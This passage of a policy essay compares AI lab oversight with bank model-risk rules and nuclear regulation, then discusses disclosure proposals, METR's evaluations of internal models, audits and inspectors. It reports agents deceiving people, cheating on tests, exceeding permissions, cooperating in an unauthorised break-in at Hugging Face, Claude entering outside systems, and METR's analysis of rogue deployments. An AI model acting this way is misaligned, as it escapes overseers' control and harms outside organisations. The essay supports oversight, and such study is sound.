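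JPMorgan's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), later found that the bank was using 40 VaR models that its own reviewers had rejected. The review group had also asked for documents on one of the investment office's models but never received them. The bank used that model for several years without internal approval, and the group did not tell senior management.

The OCC also failed to discover the trades, and the Senate investigators criticised it for this, the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported. According to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, the bank had sent the OCC reports showing hundreds of breaches of its risk rules, but officials were concentrating on parts of the bank they thought riskier. The bank therefore had a second team that lacked influence, and a regulator that had access but paid too little attention.

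Banking is the most similar of the four fields to a frontier developer that divides its builders, approvers and auditors into three lines. A developer whose model approaches a risk threshold could do what JPMorgan did and change how it measures the risk instead of reducing it. OpenAI rewrote its safety framework when it already had Astra, which left it open to the suspicion of doing this but doesn't show that it weakened the framework.

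Under the bank guidance, a bank that adjusts a model should run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with actual outcomes. This simple remedy would transfer well to AI. A company that replaced a test for dangerous capabilities could publish the results of both the old and new tests for a year. If the new test made the same model look half as dangerous, the company would have to explain why.

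But banks can check their forecasts far more often than AI companies can. In a year of about 250 trading days, losses should exceed a 95 percent VaR on roughly 12 days, so a model is probably wrong if losses exceed its VaR on 40 days or never. No AI company can check its estimate of a catastrophe this way, because no catastrophe has happened. JPMorgan also bore its own trading losses, which gave its shareholders a reason to demand better controls. An AI developer may pay little or nothing when its agent damages another company's servers.

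### What replaced SR 11-7

US regulators withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the principle of effective challenge and still calls for enough independence to allow objective criticism. But it judges validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' position in the organisation, and it accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

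A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators plan to ask for information about them, according to KPMG (2026). Banks have 15 years of practice in independent challenge to draw on when they build a statistical credit-scoring model, but for now a bank that builds an agent to do the same work has to decide for itself how much of that practice to apply.

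### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built reactors and nuclear weapons for the government. From 1954 it also had to promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics argued that an agency responsible for the industry's growth would hesitate to impose expensive precautions. Their case grew stronger in 1972 and 1973, when specialists from the AEC's own laboratories testified at public hearings that they doubted the agency's criteria for emergency reactor cooling.

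Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of commercial reactors, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over most of the AEC's other work. This separated promotion from regulation for power companies' reactors. But the government's own weapons plants and most of its research reactors stayed outside the NRC's authority, so the organisation that ran them also oversaw their safety. The EU AI Act may have the same gap for models that a developer keeps for its own use.

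The government had reasons for leaving its own sites out, including military secrecy, but its safety record was poor. At the Hanford site in Washington state, plutonium production left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, some of which have leaked. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body whose staff can enter the Department of Energy's defence sites and read secret documents. The Board can't fine anyone or close a plant. It issues recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject them and explain any rejection.

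The Board's history shows why a right of access needs precise wording. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed what the Board could see, and Congress responded the next year by amending the law to guarantee "prompt and unfettered access". Attempts to introduce stronger outside control have failed so far. In 1995 an advisory committee recommended that outside regulators oversee almost all safety at the department's nuclear sites. The department tested the idea with the NRC at a few sites, then decided against it.

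The Department of Energy resembles a frontier developer more closely than the AEC does, because the AEC mostly drew criticism for how it regulated other organisations' reactors. The Board also gives a good reason to doubt developers who say their models are too sensitive for outsiders to examine. If cleared specialists can inspect a nuclear weapons plant without publishing its secrets, they could probably inspect an unreleased model too. Proposals for AI inspectors and auditors partly assume that such inspections are possible.

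An AI company is harder to oversee for two reasons. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and measure radiation from outside the site, but stealing a model's weights leaves the original in place, and an agent's network traffic can look like anyone else's. The department is also part of the government, so Congress controls its budget and can question its leaders under oath about any site, whereas legislators have far less control over a private company.

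The choice of regulator also matters. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI, but the department also promotes AI through its own research programme and works with the leading developers. The AEC had a similar dual role before 1974.

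## Disclosure, audits and evaluators from outside

Congress gave the nuclear safety board its access by law, but outsiders have so far mostly seen what AI companies chose to show them. The table lists several ways to involve a second party when one company is the developer, deployer and user, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | Who chooses and pays the outsider | What the company can withhold |
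|---|---|---|---|
| Published information | What the company publishes | Nobody, since anyone can read it | Anything the law does not require |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Summaries, such as the quarterly ones under SB 53 | The state | The tests and data behind the summaries |
| Outside evaluators with access | Internal documents, and sometimes models, logs and staff | The company invites them; donors or the company pay | Whatever the access agreement leaves out, and often parts of the published findings |
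| Mandatory audit | Unredacted records of whether the company followed the rules | Normally the company | Little from the auditor, more from the public |
| Resident inspectors | Daily work, including decisions in progress | The state, which can charge the company a levy | Little, if the law guarantees access |
| Power to halt use | Nothing extra | The state | Whatever the regulator's other sources miss |

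The power to halt use is the strongest of these arrangements because it changes what the company may do, but a regulator needs one of the others to know when to exercise it.

### What a company could disclose

SB 53 makes large developers send California summaries of their internal risk assessments but doesn't specify which facts the summaries must include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list for both public and confidential reports. The paper, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers any model that does "privileged tasks" inside its developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. This scope is sensibly wider than the usual definition of internal deployment, because a model on sale may have far more permissions inside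 its developer than any customer would give it.

| Category | Examples of disclosures | Reason for secrecy | Proposed compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of coding and AI research; the share of internal computing that goes to internal models | Rivals could learn of a new training run or speed up their own research | Tell regulators first and publish after a short delay; summarise the computing figures |
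| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; how many changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | Rivals could copy workflows; critics could object to weak oversight | A general description for the public, details for trusted third parties |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; stress tests of safeguards; scores on tests for misalignment | Attackers or misaligned models could learn how to evade the safeguards | Publish alignment methods; share details of safeguards through secure channels |
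| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Gaps could embarrass the company | A public summary and a confidential review |

The compromises address concerns about trade secrets better than concerns about embarrassment. News of a training run loses most of its value to a rival once the model is on sale, but a company that lets agents work for days without supervision will look careless whenever it discloses this. Charnock and colleagues accept that confidential reports protect a company's reputation with the public but not with regulators. They also warn that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own governance closely.

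They would prioritise four disclosures: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how far internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The last would be especially informative about a company that automates its own research. If the San Francisco company reported 90 percent in January and 40 percent in April, an outsider would know that people were checking much less of the agents' work, but not whether the unreviewed changes were safe.

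Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a system card appears only with a release and may omit research that did not contribute to any particular model.

Outsiders can't verify such a report by reading it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later expose them. That gives some protection against lies, but an accurate statement can still tell readers too little. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic described a large gain in research speed from AI that fell short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too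 high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference in wording was important because Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR discovered this difference because Anthropic had let it read the private report. It had even more access for its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how their staff used the models. METR could also read the models' written reasoning. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public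 evidence METR published, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR investigated whether agents inside an AI company could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

METR tested agents on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and on eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

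METR took its evidence of motive from public system cards, incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. It also examined the companies' monitoring, which had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

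METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The Hugging Face break-in two months later fits these conclusions fairly well. It was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI's staff had started the agents, but hundreds of them cooperated in an attack that nobody had authorised. OpenAI traced them within about a day once it investigated seriously, but until then they had hardly needed to hide. METR's reassurance about active investigations therefore depends on the company noticing that it should start one.

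METR's report covered February and March. OpenAI's agents left their first known note on the shared service on 12 May, a week before METR published it. METR argues that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing one model when it is released. This is clearly right for internal use, since a model that its developer never releases would otherwise not be reviewed. However, an assessment can go out of date within weeks.

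### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews the risk assessments that Anthropic writes about itself. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other material. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The evaluators did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version of its report, so an outside review can improve a document even when the company has the final say over it.

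Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2. It includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but a company's own model is hardly independent of the company. METR published separate reviews of two sections, under different terms.

| | Frontier Risk Report (May) | Review on misalignment (October) | Review on automated research (November) |
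|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What METR saw | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | The private Risk Report and extensive other non-public data |
| Company's control over publication | Could approve which non-public evidence appeared | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
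| What happened | METR published a common report and gave each company a private one | Anthropic redacted nothing | Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

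The risk is low mainly because Anthropic's models have limited capabilities, so this reassurance weakens as the company makes them more useful. If monitoring or training had been the main reason, the company could try to improve both as its models advanced.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about it.

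In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the pace of research in more depth. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

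METR saw much more in November than in October, but its readers could check less of the reasoning. This is a common result of deeper access, because evaluators who see more confidential information base more of their judgement on facts they can't publish. The right to disclose redactions helps, because readers then know where they have to rely on METR's word.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, wants companies to publish more of their evidence about risk. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that the science isn't yet mature enough to support current talk of verification and auditing. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the existing tests. If experts rely on private evidence and judgement,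 others can't find their mistakes or develop better standards. This is a good reason to publish test methods and results, though it applies less to details that would help someone evade a safeguard.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes a team of six with company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that publishing some information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so it shows that information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and reasoning. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio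 and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Outside evaluators can be useful even before they examine anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found a set its scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company looked again at records it already had because of an outside request, as it might have done after a customer's complaint.

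Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised this kind of access in September and compared it to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the writer SE Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, while a bank can't send its regulator away. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge gives METR no legal right to stay.

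### The audit duty in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have outside auditors check each year whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A company that dislikes the results cannot stop the audits, although it might look for a more lenient auditor.

An audit of this kind tests compliance, whereas METR also considered in its reviews whether the precautions were good enough. Suppose the San Francisco company promises in its framework that people will check 5 percent of the code its agents write. An auditor could sample the records and find that people checked only 2 percent. But if the company kept its promise, the auditor would have no grounds to object that 5 percent was too little. Cotra's doubts about methods are less of a problem for the Illinois audit than for a general verdict on safety, because an auditor can compare records with a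 written promise even while scientists disagree about how to measure misalignment.

The yearly interval is a weakness. If agents rewrite one another's tools every day, the auditor may be examining arrangements that ended months ago. Short unannounced visits between audits would help, but they are closer to inspection than to auditing.

### Inspectors and a power to stop

Resident inspectors would watch the work as it happened. Unlike METR's team, they would answer to the state, which would appoint them and guarantee their access. An inspector at OpenAI on 27 June could have read the alert about odd network activity and asked why the evaluation was continuing. It is less certain that anyone would have thought to ask, because JPMorgan's regulator had access and still missed the bank's growing losses.

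The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee supports binding rules in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including insufficient control over training, containment and internal deployment before release. The rules also provide no statutory access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee made recommendations on all ten gaps and wants containment to be enforceable.

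The committee values the UK AI Security Institute's work but points out that the Institute is not a regulator. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so nothing guarantees access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The committee also thinks Britain may need a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Such a duty would suit models that a company uses only internally, since it need not depend on a sale.

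Twelve days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles, according to Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. One is independent verification by experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Byrne, the committee's chair, asked whether the companies would accept this, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic had redacted. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted intervention.

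British law could apply to Google DeepMind's work in London, but the committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's reach develop most of the leading models. The government could refuse to let a foreign company sell a dangerous model in Britain, but that threat means little if the company never plans to sell the model.

The EU's AI Office has a similar difficulty. Under the AI Act it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these remedies are designed for models on the market. It can also order measures to reduce risk, which would suit internal use better, if the Act covers internally used models at all.

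A regulator would often be too slow to stop an attack. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days, and the staff of the company running an evaluation can shut it down in minutes. Requiring a regulator's permission to restart evaluations would be more practical. The restrictions that OpenAI added before restarting its cyber evaluations on 7 July failed within a day. If OpenAI had needed permission, officials could have asked for proof that the restrictions worked before the agents were switched back on.

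### Leaks, cost and the supply of auditors

Every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. Two incidents at METR show that this concern is reasonable. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's network that it had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

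Evaluators can avoid much of the risk of leaking secrets by working on the developer's premises and equipment, because the secrets then don't have to pass through their own network. A company can also wait to disclose some information until rivals can no longer use it, and share its most sensitive details under confidentiality agreements. A determined evaluator could still leak, but so could the company's employees, who are far more numerous.

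Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. Charnock and colleagues do not estimate what the disclosures they propose would cost, but they expect most of the expense at the start, when a company has to make an inventory of its internal models. Later reports could reuse test results and safety arguments that the company already has, though running difficult benchmarks still takes computing power and skilled staff. Companies could save effort by basing a report's length on how much has changed, so that a quarter with few changes needs only a short update.

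Qualified people are harder to find than money. If 15 companies each needed a team the size of METR's six at Anthropic, they would need 90 specialists, many of whom could earn more working for a developer. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff to check even Anthropic. Accenture and similar firms can supply more people, but auditing a company's procedures takes different skills from recognising when a model is faking good behaviour. Governments could start with compliance audits, which need fewer specialists, and send the specialists to the companies whose agents have the widest permissions.

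The most difficult problem is that evaluators depend on goodwill. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with people from AI labs. Gyges argues that if the rules for accountants applied, METR would probably have to step aside from work on Anthropic. Access can also depend on individual employees, and OpenAI's dismissals may have made them more cautious.

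METR was willing to criticise Anthropic even though Anthropic could veto its review, which is good evidence of METR's honesty. But readers would never see a review that a company blocked, so this criticism is not evidence about blocked reviews. Donations help METR stay financially independent, but they don't give it a right of access to the companies it reviews.

A regulator could solve part of this problem by choosing each company's evaluator and paying it from a levy on all large developers. The evaluator would then lose nothing by reporting bad news, and the company could not replace it with a more lenient one. Rotating evaluators regularly would limit friendships between them and company staff, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.
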